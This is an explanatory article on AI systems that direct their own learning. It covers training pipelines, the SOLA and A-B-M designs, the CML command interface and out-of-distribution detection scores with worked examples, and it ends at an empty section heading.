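# Self-directed learning by AI systems, and how it can be overseen

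## What does it mean for an AI system to direct its own learning?

Self-directed learning in artificial intelligence is learning in which the system makes some or all of the decisions about what, when and how to learn. Few systems in use today do much of it. Engineers decide what a system should be able to do, gather the training data, run the training and judge the result. After release, the system changes little until they build the next version.

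### How people make a model

Today's chatbots run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting these weights. Before training, people collect data, mostly text from the web, books and computer code, and filter out what they judge useless or harmful.

Then comes pretraining, which is training by prediction. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An algorithm compares this guess with the actual text and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the right continuation more likely. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, set out the general scheme. For a collection of N samples, it comes down to finding the weights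 θ that make this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(u_i),\, v_i\big)$$

Here a procedure splits each sample into an input u (the passage so far) and a target v (the next word), and the loss L measures how far the output of the network f is from the target. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the targets are already in it. People still have to supply both the data and the splitting procedure, and the three researchers point out that each takes considerable expertise.

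A pretrained model continues text well but has no particular inclination to be helpful or correct. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Its vocabulary comes from the study of agents. An agent is a system that takes actions in an environment and observes the results, its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in a given situation, and a reward is a number that tells it how well it did. The aim is a policy that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

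$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Each r is the reward for the action taken at one step, from step 0 to step T. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a language model, the weights define the policy, and the actions are the words it writes or the software tools it calls. The reward may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests.

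Developers now rely heavily on this stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on existing models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Human labour has also shifted. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a podcast with two people from Prime Intellect, compares building tasks, simulators and reward functions to the data labelling of earlier years.

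After testing, the developer releases the model, and its weights normally stay fixed from then on. The context, meaning the text and other input the model has in front of it while it works, can still change. If a user pastes in a company's style guide, the model will answer in that style, but a new conversation without the guide will show no trace of it. Telling a chatbot that it did well also leaves its weights unchanged, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and for now this is a good thing, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that deployed models learn essentially nothing, and that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts.

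### Six decisions

The human part of this process comes down to six decisions, each of which could in principle pass to the machine.

| Decision | Who makes it in ordinary development | What it would mean for the system to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Engineers read test scores and user complaints | The system detects that its predictions fail or that it lacks some piece of knowledge |
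| Choosing what to learn | Managers and researchers rank skills by their value | The system picks the next skill or question to work on |
| Obtaining data | Teams collect text, hire experts, build simulators | The system explores, experiments or writes its own exercises |
| Defining success | People write the loss and the reward | The system computes its own reward or devises its own tests |
| Updating the system | Engineers start a training run and choose its settings | The system changes its own weights, stored notes or code |
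| Approving the result | Staff evaluate the new version and decide on release | The system checks the change and keeps it or undoes it |

Self-direction is therefore a matter of degree, and calling a system "autonomous" is not very informative without specifying which decision is meant. A system that is regularly updated does not necessarily direct its own learning either. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (August 2026), Javed, a co-founder of the start-up Oak Lab, cites the autocomplete model in the coding tool Cursor as a real case of continual learning. The model's weights keep changing, but by Javed's description, the company gathers data from many users and then updates the model in one batch.

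Unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning are easy to confuse with self-directed learning. Unsupervised learning does without human labels, but in pretraining, its best-known example, people still choose the data. Dupoux and colleagues note that unsupervised methods have no built-in way to decide what data would be useful next. Reinforcement learning gives the model more freedom to act, though usually within environments that people have designed. In an October 2025 essay preserved in Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, calls these environments "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that developers have prescribed.

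Acting autonomously is also different from directing one's own learning. A coding agent may work for hours without supervision, choosing its own steps, and finish with its weights unchanged. The distinction is less clear when an agent looks up the manual for an unfamiliar library, because it has noticed a gap in its knowledge and obtained data to fill it. If it retains none of this after the task, it has directed its learning only within its context.

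AI doing AI research is the hardest category to distinguish from self-directed learning, partly because journalists and companies often use one name for both. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover both Google DeepMind's interest in models that go on learning "out in the wild" and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher designs experiments and training methods, typically for some other model, and its own weights need not change. A robot that relearns its grip after a motor wears down is directing its own learning without any knowledge of machine learning. The two categories overlap when a system's research is used to train its own successor.

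### Why researchers want it

The most practical reason for an AI system to direct its own learning is that the world keeps departing from its training data. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), from the NYU Center for Data Science, describes how a robot can practise for millions of steps and then meet different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. It introduces a system that adjusts to such mismatches while it plans. More training data helps only up to a point because, Dupoux and colleagues argue, real situations include an endless supply of rare cases and their mix shifts over time. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on data closer to the intended use, which requires human experts each time. Dupoux and colleagues would rather build the ability to adapt into the system, and they sketch one of several existing designs for a complete self-directed learner.

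*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a more ambitious case, based on what machines could learn that people cannot teach them. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, his former student, worked on DeepMind's Go-playing programs. They claim that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that even unlimited human data would not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They argue that progress therefore needs a source of data that improves as the learner improves. Experience meets this need because a more capable agent reaches situations that a weaker one never could, whereas a strong learner outgrows any fixed method of generating artificial data.

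Their main example is AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that in 2024 became the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. In terms of the six decisions, AlphaProof obtained its own data, but people had chosen mathematics as the subject, and the proof checker determined what counted as success.

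Silver and Sutton also want to change how success is defined. They argue that when a human expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, the system can never find a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They would use grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. For example, a rating of a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from someone who has eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe. People would still influence the reward. If a user asked for help with fitness, a neural network might turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust it according to how satisfied the user seemed, so that a little human feedback would guide a large amount of unsupervised practice.

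The argument's premise about data has some support. The research group Epoch AI projects that developers will use up the stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), between 2026 and 2032, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data ...* (2026). The same article reports that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic (machine-generated) tokens and that Nvidia has released a synthetic corpus of about 10 trillion, so a shortage of human text does not by itself stop training. AlphaProof is also a favourable example, because a proof checker gives a definite verdict with very little computation. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this type succeeded in games but never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect the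 new agents to do so, but for most subjects outside mathematics and programming this was still a forecast when they wrote.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed also make an argument that would hold even if good data never ran out. Javed gave an early version in a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). He argued that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent is too small to represent the best policy, even after seeing infinite data.

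Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that the point was obvious, since the world contains many other agents, each as complicated as the one doing the learning. Any policy must therefore be a rough approximation. An agent does best with an approximation fitted to its part of the world, and it has to fit a new one when it moves to another part or the world changes around it. A model with fixed weights has to spread its capacity over every situation its makers could foresee.

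*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) tries to make the idea of a big world precise by defining L(c), the lowest prediction error that any agent of capacity c can reach. Capacity limits how many bits of information about its past the agent can carry forward. In a big world, L(c) should keep falling substantially as c grows, however large c already is, so there is always more for a bigger agent to learn. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that a capacity limit imposed from outside can be arbitrary. In their version, the agent is part of the environment it has to predict, which constrains it whatever its size.

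These results show what follows if the world is big in the required sense. Whether a given job meets that condition is an empirical question, and a fixed policy may be adequate for a narrow and stable one. The hypothesis also doesn't specify who should make the learning decisions. Even if no fixed model stays adequate, a company could retrain its model every week, with its engineers making all of those decisions.

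Javed also argues that synthetic training data takes expert labour. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, producing such data would require experts who already know what good data looks like, whereas the drone could produce the relevant experience by flying. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, countered that several companies have trained self-driving cars largely in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers built the simulator, and how often they had to correct it when the cars drove on real roads. He accepts that simulators are useful, but thinks that agents should learn their own and repair them from experience. Self-driving cars do show that the human-run method can work where enough money is at stake. Javed's argument is stronger for the many tasks that will never justify hiring a team to build a simulator.

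### Whether learning in context is enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that any of this is necessary. Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on the question in a February 2026 interview. According to Stellar Moments' summary, Patel argued that people are valuable at work because they learn on the job. A video editor, for example, builds up six months of understanding of what a client wants, which current models struggle to match. Amodei answered that the problem may not exist, because pretraining on a vast range of material gives models broad abilities, reinforcement learning sharpens them, and a context window of a million tokens can hold most of what is specific to a job. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports his view that learning in context falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. The commentary also raises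 a practical objection to learning on the job, which is that it is unclear what happens to the acquired knowledge when the developer replaces the model every two months.

Patel had defended part of this position against Sutton a few months earlier. In *Richard Sutton*, he pointed out that a pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, so reinforcement learning has something to build on, and that within its context a model can already drop a failing approach and try another. Sutton replied that a language model predicts what a person would say and has no real expectation about what the world will do next, so it cannot be surprised by events and change in response. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

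The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers may pretrain as much as they like, and that he objects only to learning stopping afterwards. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that an agent may adapt either by changing its weights or in context. They differ from Amodei over how much a model can learn in context. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are, cannot walk, and over two or three years learn to walk again by watching their feet. He takes this as evidence that a learner must be able to revise its most basic skills, and he doubts that added context can do that for a model. On the other side, *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay, predicts that ordinary improvements in note-keeping and long contexts will make a modest kind of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, with no theoretical breakthrough.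 That may be enough for much office work, where what a newcomer has to learn can often be written down, but it is less promising for physical skills such as a robot's balance.

Even where the context suffices, something still has to make the six decisions. A model can use only what is already in its context window, and *In-context learning presupposes context engineering* argues against Amodei that something must first decide which knowledge is relevant, find it, organise it and load it. In many products, engineers write the software that does this. If the model instead chooses what to look up and what to keep for next time, it is directing its own learning, even though its weights don't change.

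## What parts would a self-directed learner need?

Two research groups have published plans for a machine that would make most of the six decisions itself. One plan, SOLA, starts with a system that has a task and adds what it needs to learn from surprises while doing it. The other, the A-B-M design, is modeled on animal learning and replaces the engineers in today's training pipeline with a control component.

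### SOLA: learning on the job

Most classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories, rely on a closed-world assumption. If $Y_{train}$ is the set of categories in the training data and $Y_{use}$ is the set that turns up once the system is at work, the assumption is:

$$Y_{use} \subseteq Y_{train}$$

In an open world, some of the categories in $Y_{use}$ are missing from $Y_{train}$. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) presents a design for this case called SOLA (Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation). A SOLA system has a main job, and what it learns after deployment helps it do that job. It starts learning when it encounters something that fits none of its categories.

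A self-directed learning system has eight components. A model does the job and flags anything unfamiliar. A relevance module determines whether the unfamiliar thing matters to the job, and a characteriser describes it in terms of what the system has already learned. An adaptor plans a response, a risk module assesses what could go wrong, and an interaction module communicates with people or other AI agents. A learner then updates the model. The components can draw on a knowledge base of earlier lessons and general facts about the world.

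The running example is a robot that greets guests in a hotel. It already recognises John and greets him by name. When David comes in for the first time, the robot's vision system compares him with the people it can recognise and finds no match close enough, which makes him a novelty. Because he is a person with luggage, the robot characterises him as a new guest, which makes him relevant to its job. It welcomes him, asks his name and takes pictures of him. The name serves as a label and the pictures as training data. The robot then learns to recognise David incrementally, without retraining on every earlier guest, and can greet him by name on his next visit.

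The robot responds differently to other arrivals. If a new object looks like a dog, the robot reports it to a hotel employee, takes pictures and can ask the employee what it is called. It then learns the new category so that it will recognise the next dog. If the newcomer is a person without luggage, such as a delivery worker, the robot neither responds nor learns to recognise them. It also ignores unfamiliar inanimate objects. When it cannot tell what it is looking at, it takes a low-risk default action, such as doing nothing. In an earlier version of the design, described in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), the robot can also call the staff when it is unsure.

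The luggage rule is rough, because a courier with a large parcel could pass for a guest, and a new guest who arrived without luggage would get no greeting. To apply the rule, the robot must recognise people, luggage and animals before it starts work, and somebody has to tell it that luggage marks a guest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a system cannot characterise anything without a great deal of prior knowledge, but they consider the task feasible because most jobs allow only a limited set of responses. For example, a self-driving car can slow down, stop or swerve, and its designers can work backwards from these responses to the features it must recognise, such as whether an object is moving and in which direction.

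The steps do not always run in the same order. Characterisation sometimes comes first, as when the robot has to notice the missing luggage before it can judge the delivery worker irrelevant. SOLA allows for this because most of its components can exchange information in both directions.

How much risk the system can take depends on the job. If the robot mistakes a returning guest for a stranger, the hotel may get a bad review, while a similar mistake by a self-driving car could kill someone. Liu and colleagues want the system to revise its estimates of risk from experience. In their example, a car meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road and asks its passenger, who explains that it is tar. The car crosses many such patches safely, then slips on one, and afterwards slows down for shiny black surfaces. A car could also copy the vehicle in front. Liu and colleagues regard trial and error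 on the road as very dangerous, because a car cannot undo its actions.

### CML: a working example

To show that SOLA is feasible, Liu and colleagues describe CML (Command Matching and Learning), a text interface similar to Siri or Alexa. Its developers built it before SOLA existed, and its parts were matched to the SOLA design afterwards. A developer lists the actions that an application can perform and writes a few sample commands for each, called seed commands, such as "switch off the light in X1", where X1 stands for a room. CML compares what a user types with the seed commands and carries out the action that fits best.

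Suppose a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and CML finds no match. It treats the failure as a novelty, identifies which part of the command it can match, and offers the most similar actions: switching the light off, switching it on or changing its colour. The user picks the first, and CML adds "turn off the light in X1" to the seed commands for that action. From then on, the phrase works for every user. CML limits the number of questions to avoid annoying people, and when it has no good guess, it asks the user to rephrase the command. It has no real relevance step, because it treats every command it fails to match as worth learning.

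CML's learning is modest. It adds a line to a list without changing any weights, and it cannot acquire any action the developer has not provided.

In *Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface*, Mazumder, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much the learning helps. They asked five graduate students to write commands for two applications, including some commands that no available action could carry out. They then ran CML on the commands in random order, with and without learning. The table gives the share that CML handled correctly when it matched commands by shared words.

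| Test | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging coloured blocks (313 commands) | 67.73% | 68.69% |
| Designing a web page (206 commands) | 80.58% | 83.98% |
| Three easily confused web-page actions | 82.92% | 90.24% |

CML got three more block commands and seven more web-page commands right. It improved most on three web-page actions that take the same kinds of input and can be told apart only by the wording of the command. A later summary, *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems* (2020), reports a 3.6% gain from interactive learning. Mazumder and colleagues point out that few test commands resembled the newly learned ones, and they expect larger gains when many users repeat similar requests. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2022) similarly argues that commercial assistants serve so many people that learning even a little from each would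 add up. This is plausible, but the CML experiment had only five users and could not test it.

CML was also poor at detecting its own failures. After each command, it asked the user whether it had understood correctly, and it treated silence as a yes. One version of CML identified only a third of the 42 block commands that no action could carry out. It did better on the web-page task, where it identified 71% of the 14 impossible commands. Some failures came from vocabulary. For example, CML could not connect "ring shaped" with the category "circular". *Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Liu, 2021) describes a later version that also learns such words from users.

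Users can also teach a system false things, by mistake or to fool it, as Liu and Mazumder (2021) warn in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*. Liu proposes that a chatbot should store each new piece of knowledge as unverified and ask other users about it in later conversations.

### The A-B-M design: observing and acting

Dupoux and colleagues describe a broader learner that would acquire perception, movement and social skills from raw experience, as a child does. Its first part, System A, learns by observing, building a predictive model of whatever data it receives. Infants learn this way when they become better at hearing the sounds of their native language between 6 and 12 months of age. Pretraining a language model is also System A learning. This kind of learning works well with large amounts of data, but it can't choose that data, and it has trouble separating causes from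 correlations because it only observes.

System B learns by acting, using trial and error to work towards a goal, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover solutions nobody has demonstrated. However, it may need a huge number of attempts even for a simple task, because the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of ways a body can move. Dupoux and colleagues put the number of ways to move at roughly 200 to 300 in robotics.

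Each system can make up for weaknesses in the other. System A can condense camera images into compact descriptions and predict the results of actions, so that System B can plan instead of trying everything. It can also supply an intrinsic reward, a reward the system computes from its own state, such as surprise. System B collects better data for System A, such as by turning a camera towards something puzzling or moving an object to see what happens. Parts of this already work. Dupoux and colleagues cite an agent that learned compact descriptions of Atari games from pixels and then played as well as an agent that received hand-coded descriptions.

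In their view, current systems lack a flexible way of switching between the two. Language models go through pretraining and reinforcement learning in a fixed order, but imitation requires going back and forth. A child who copies an adult has to watch the movement, work out how to produce it with a smaller body, try it and watch again. Robotics researchers often avoid this problem by steering the robot remotely, so that the data already contains the right motor commands, but then someone has to steer the robot through every new skill.

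### System M: the controller

System M would do the switching. It is a meta-controller, the part of a system that decides when, from what and in which way the other parts learn. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the control plane of a computer network, which sets the routes without carrying the traffic. System M handles no images or motor commands itself. It follows a policy:

$$\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$$

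The meta-state $s^m$ is a summary of the system's internal condition, and the meta-action $a^m$ is what System M does in response. The summary draws on three kinds of input:

- Epistemic signals describe how the learning is going. They include prediction error, confidence, novelty and how much the system is gaining from its current activity.
- Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for important situations, such as a direct gaze or an object that is approaching fast.
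- Somatic signals come from the body, if there is one, and include energy level and pain.

System M's outputs can connect or disconnect Systems A and B, the sensors, the motors and a memory of past episodes. They can also switch a component between learning and running without learning, give it a target or an internal reward, and replay stored experience. To learn from imagination, for example, System M would feed Systems A and B from memory, send the resulting actions to an internal simulation instead of the motors, and start training on the imagined attempts that succeeded. To learn from a teacher, it would react to pointing or a commanding tone of voice, pass on whatever the teacher was drawing attention to, and weight the lesson by how much it trusts the teacher.

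Systems A and B would change throughout the machine's life, while System M's rules would stay fixed. Dupoux and colleagues argue for this mainly from biology. They model System M on controls they think evolution built into animals, which determine when to explore, plan and act. Many of the signals involved are simple enough for evolution to find. An infant's preference for faces, for instance, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. They concede that fixed rules may seem extreme, since people acquire new learning strategies at school, but they answer that a fixed controller can still produce advanced ways of learning by connecting the same parts differently, as it would for teaching and imagination. This makes those two cases plausible, but it doesn't show that one set of rules would be adequate wherever people might use such a machine. The design is a blueprint,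 so there is no working system to test.

### The two-level optimisation

If System M's rules cannot change during the machine's life, something has to set them beforehand. This is difficult because the three systems depend on one another. System A needs data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's descriptions, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose to search for all three starting points together, in imitation of evolution. A set of numbers φ plays the role of a genome, and the task is to find the φ that solves:

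$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, Env)$$

Init builds a newborn agent from φ. In the inner loop, the agent lives in an environment, Env, while M controls how Systems A and B change at each step. M itself stays the same, so it has no step number. At the end of the agent's life, the fitness function $\mathcal{L}$ scores how Systems A and B developed, and lower scores are better. The outer loop then adjusts φ and starts again with new agents.

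The outer loop would need a great deal of computation, because an entire life gives it only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points to learn from. A million lives with a million data points each would already add up to a trillion data points. The simulators would have to run faster than real time and still be realistic enough to teach perception, movement and social contact. Researchers have mostly studied two-level problems in fairly simple settings, and their methods run into severe difficulties with larger systems.

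One proposed remedy is to start with predictable environments and gradually make them more varied, so that the three systems can evolve together. Dupoux and colleagues add that the same principles could work for more modest machines in simpler environments. They wrote in March 2026 that fully autonomous learners of broad scope were probably decades away.

### How the designs divide the six decisions

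| Decision | SOLA | A-B-M design |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | The model flags input that fits no known category | System M monitors prediction error and uncertainty |
| Choosing what to learn | The relevance module selects what matters to a job that people have set | System M directs attention according to its fixed rules |
| Obtaining data | The system asks people for labels, takes pictures or searches the web | System B acts and explores; System M replays memories |
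| Defining success | People's labels, or an internal reward where the system learns by trial and error | System M sets internal targets and rewards; people write the fitness function |
| Updating the system | The learner adds the new category | System M switches Systems A and B into learning mode |
| Approving the result | No separate check before an update takes effect | No separate check during the machine's life; the fitness function scores the life as a whole |

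SOLA doesn't need engineers after deployment, but it still depends heavily on people. David gives his name, the hotel employee identifies the dog, and the CML user picks the right option from a list. Liu and colleagues point out that training data collected this way is free. In effect, the design moves the labelling from paid annotators to customers and staff.

In the A-B-M design, people would make only the fitness function and the environments by hand, but those are large contributions. The fitness function determines which learners the search favours, and the environments determine what those learners can experience. Javed's question about how many engineers it takes to build a simulator applies here too. A finished A-B-M machine would need less help than a SOLA system, and curiosity signals could lead it to look for novelties instead of waiting for them to turn up in its work.

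The two groups also disagree about whether the controlling parts should learn. Liu and colleagues want every component to keep learning, including those that judge relevance and risk. A hotel robot built this way could learn that couriers carry parcels and adjust its idea of a guest, but it could also learn the wrong lesson about whom to ignore. System M's rules are fixed, which would make it a stable part for people to inspect, and Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people may need to audit it. But the internal signals that drive fixed rules can stop matching the environment. Dupoux and colleagues give addiction as an example of what this does to animals, and expect that artificial learners may be vulnerable in similar ways.

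Approval is the least developed of the six decisions in both designs. Liu and colleagues accept that a SOLA system will inevitably learn some incorrect knowledge, and they list finding and revising it as an open problem that researchers have done little work on. Dupoux and colleagues propose tests for each component and for the whole machine, such as comparing how many attempts a person and a machine need to learn a new video game. These tests could show whether a design learns well, but they would not catch an individual bad update in a deployed machine.

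## How can a system recognise what it has not been trained on?

SOLA and the A-B-M design both depend on the system detecting what is new to it, and in SOLA detecting a novelty starts the whole learning process. The system learns nothing from novelties it misses, and frequent false alarms waste its effort and its users' patience on things it has already learned.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs in kind from the data a system was trained on. Mathematically, the training examples come from one probability distribution and the OOD input comes from another.

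The input may belong to a new class, as when a program that sorts cats from dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane and neither label fits. Researchers call this semantic shift.

In covariate shift, an input belongs to a class the system was trained on, but the conditions have changed. For example, a system trained on photos of cats might be shown a cartoon cat, or a medical scan might come from another hospital's machine. These inputs still have a correct label, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that in many such cases people would rather have a system that handles the change than one that only reports it.

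Finally, a familiar thing may appear in a surprising context, such as a deer in a crowded city street. Liu and colleagues call this contextual novelty. They define it as a case where the system has learned both the thing x and the context Q, but the probability P(x|Q) of meeting x in Q is very low.

These cases call for different responses. A new class needs a label and training examples, while a noisy picture of a known class may only need cleaning up. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same point about shifts of a single type, which may require removing noise, discarding the input or retraining. An input can also be unusual without being new, such as a chief executive's salary that is far outside the range of other salaries in the company but easily recognised for what it is.

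How hard it is to recognise something new depends largely on how similar it is to what the system has learned. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives three examples of increasing difficulty. Vehicles are easy to recognise as new for a system that has learned animals, an unseen dog breed is harder for one that has learned other breeds, and medical conditions that look alike are harder still. Most of the research is about detecting new classes in single pictures. A detector built for that would not react to the deer, because the deer itself is familiar.

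### Three scores

A classifier with K classes computes one number for each class, called a logit, which is higher the more the input resembles that class. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest test of familiarity is the highest of these probabilities, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

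$$S(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Owens and colleagues use the logits directly. Their score is the negative of a quantity called the energy:

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied to this problem, goes one step further back. It uses the features, which are the numbers that the network computes just before the logits:

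$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here φ(x) is the list of features for the input, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in directions where familiar examples differ little. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class.

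For all three scores, a higher value means a more familiar input, and the system raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

### From score to decision

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses. A picture of a cat produces the logits 11 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for horse. A picture of a fox, which the network has never encountered, produces 1, 6 and 0. The highest probability for the fox is

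$$\frac{e^6}{e^1 + e^6 + e^0} \approx 0.991$$

so the network labels it a dog with 99% confidence. Its negative energy is the logarithm of the denominator, about 6.01.

For the Mahalanobis score, suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 4. The cat differs from the average cat by 1 and 2, so its squared distance is 1²/1 + 2²/4 = 2. The fox differs from the average dog, its nearest class, by 3 and 4, so its squared distance is 3²/1 + 4²/4 = 13.

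To set the thresholds, engineers take perhaps a thousand familiar pictures that they kept out of training and choose the score that 95% of them exceed. Suppose this gives 0.97 for the probability and 8.40 for the negative energy. Engineers can calculate the Mahalanobis threshold, because if two features follow a bell curve, about 95% of a class lies within a squared distance of 6.

| Score | Cat | Fox | Threshold | Alarm for the fox? |
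|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.9995 | 0.991 | 0.97 | No |
| Negative energy | 11.00 | 6.01 | 8.40 | Yes |
| Mahalanobis score | −2 | −13 | −6 | Yes |

The probability doesn't show that the fox is unfamiliar because it depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three of the fox's logits would leave its probability unchanged and raise its negative energy by 5. In a real example from Liu, Owens and colleagues, a network trained only on everyday objects gave a probability of 1.0 to an everyday object and 0.99 to a photographed house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 for the object and 7.11 for the house number.

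Although the system makes each decision here without help, people have chosen the score, the threshold and the pictures that count as familiar.

Researchers often measure a detector by the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, detectors missed an average of 51% of inputs from six unfamiliar collections when they used the highest probability and 33% when they used the energy. Lee and colleagues showed images of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Detectors caught 32% of these images using the highest probability and 55% using the plain Mahalanobis score. Making a small calculated change to each input and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%.

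The Mahalanobis method is also convenient for a system that keeps learning. Once the system has some labelled examples of foxes, it can compute their average features, update Σ, and recognise foxes without retraining the network. SOLA's novelty score is also based on the distance to the nearest known class, and Liu and colleagues mention the Mahalanobis distance as one option.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 95% with a network trained on CIFAR-10 when the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of scenes. A program that labelled parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* scored only 61% when the unfamiliar text came from blogs, because their style was too close to the newspaper's.

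### Confidence in nonsense

Neural networks often give high confidence scores to inputs far from their training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used automatic search to produce images that are meaningless to people but that leading networks labelled with 99.99% confidence as, for example, a lion.

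Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is built into a very common type of network. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If you start from an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. From there each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the fastest rates are tied, one logit pulls away from the others without limit, so that for almost every x

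$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \, p(k \mid \alpha x) = 1$$

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also show that an older design, the radial basis function network, avoids the flaw by assigning nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. When they trained ordinary networks to have low confidence on noise, confidence also fell on many unrelated images.

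A system could instead use a generative model to estimate how probable the input itself is and reject anything improbable, but such models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures. They expressed probability in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46, while pictures of house numbers, which the model had not been trained on, averaged 2.39. A model trained on pictures of clothing showed the same pattern, averaging 2.96 for clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits.

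Two other types of generative model behaved similarly. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 pictures. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the averages and variances of the two picture collections and the curvature of the model's probability function, none of which has much to do with what the pictures show.

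### Whether the scores measure novelty at all

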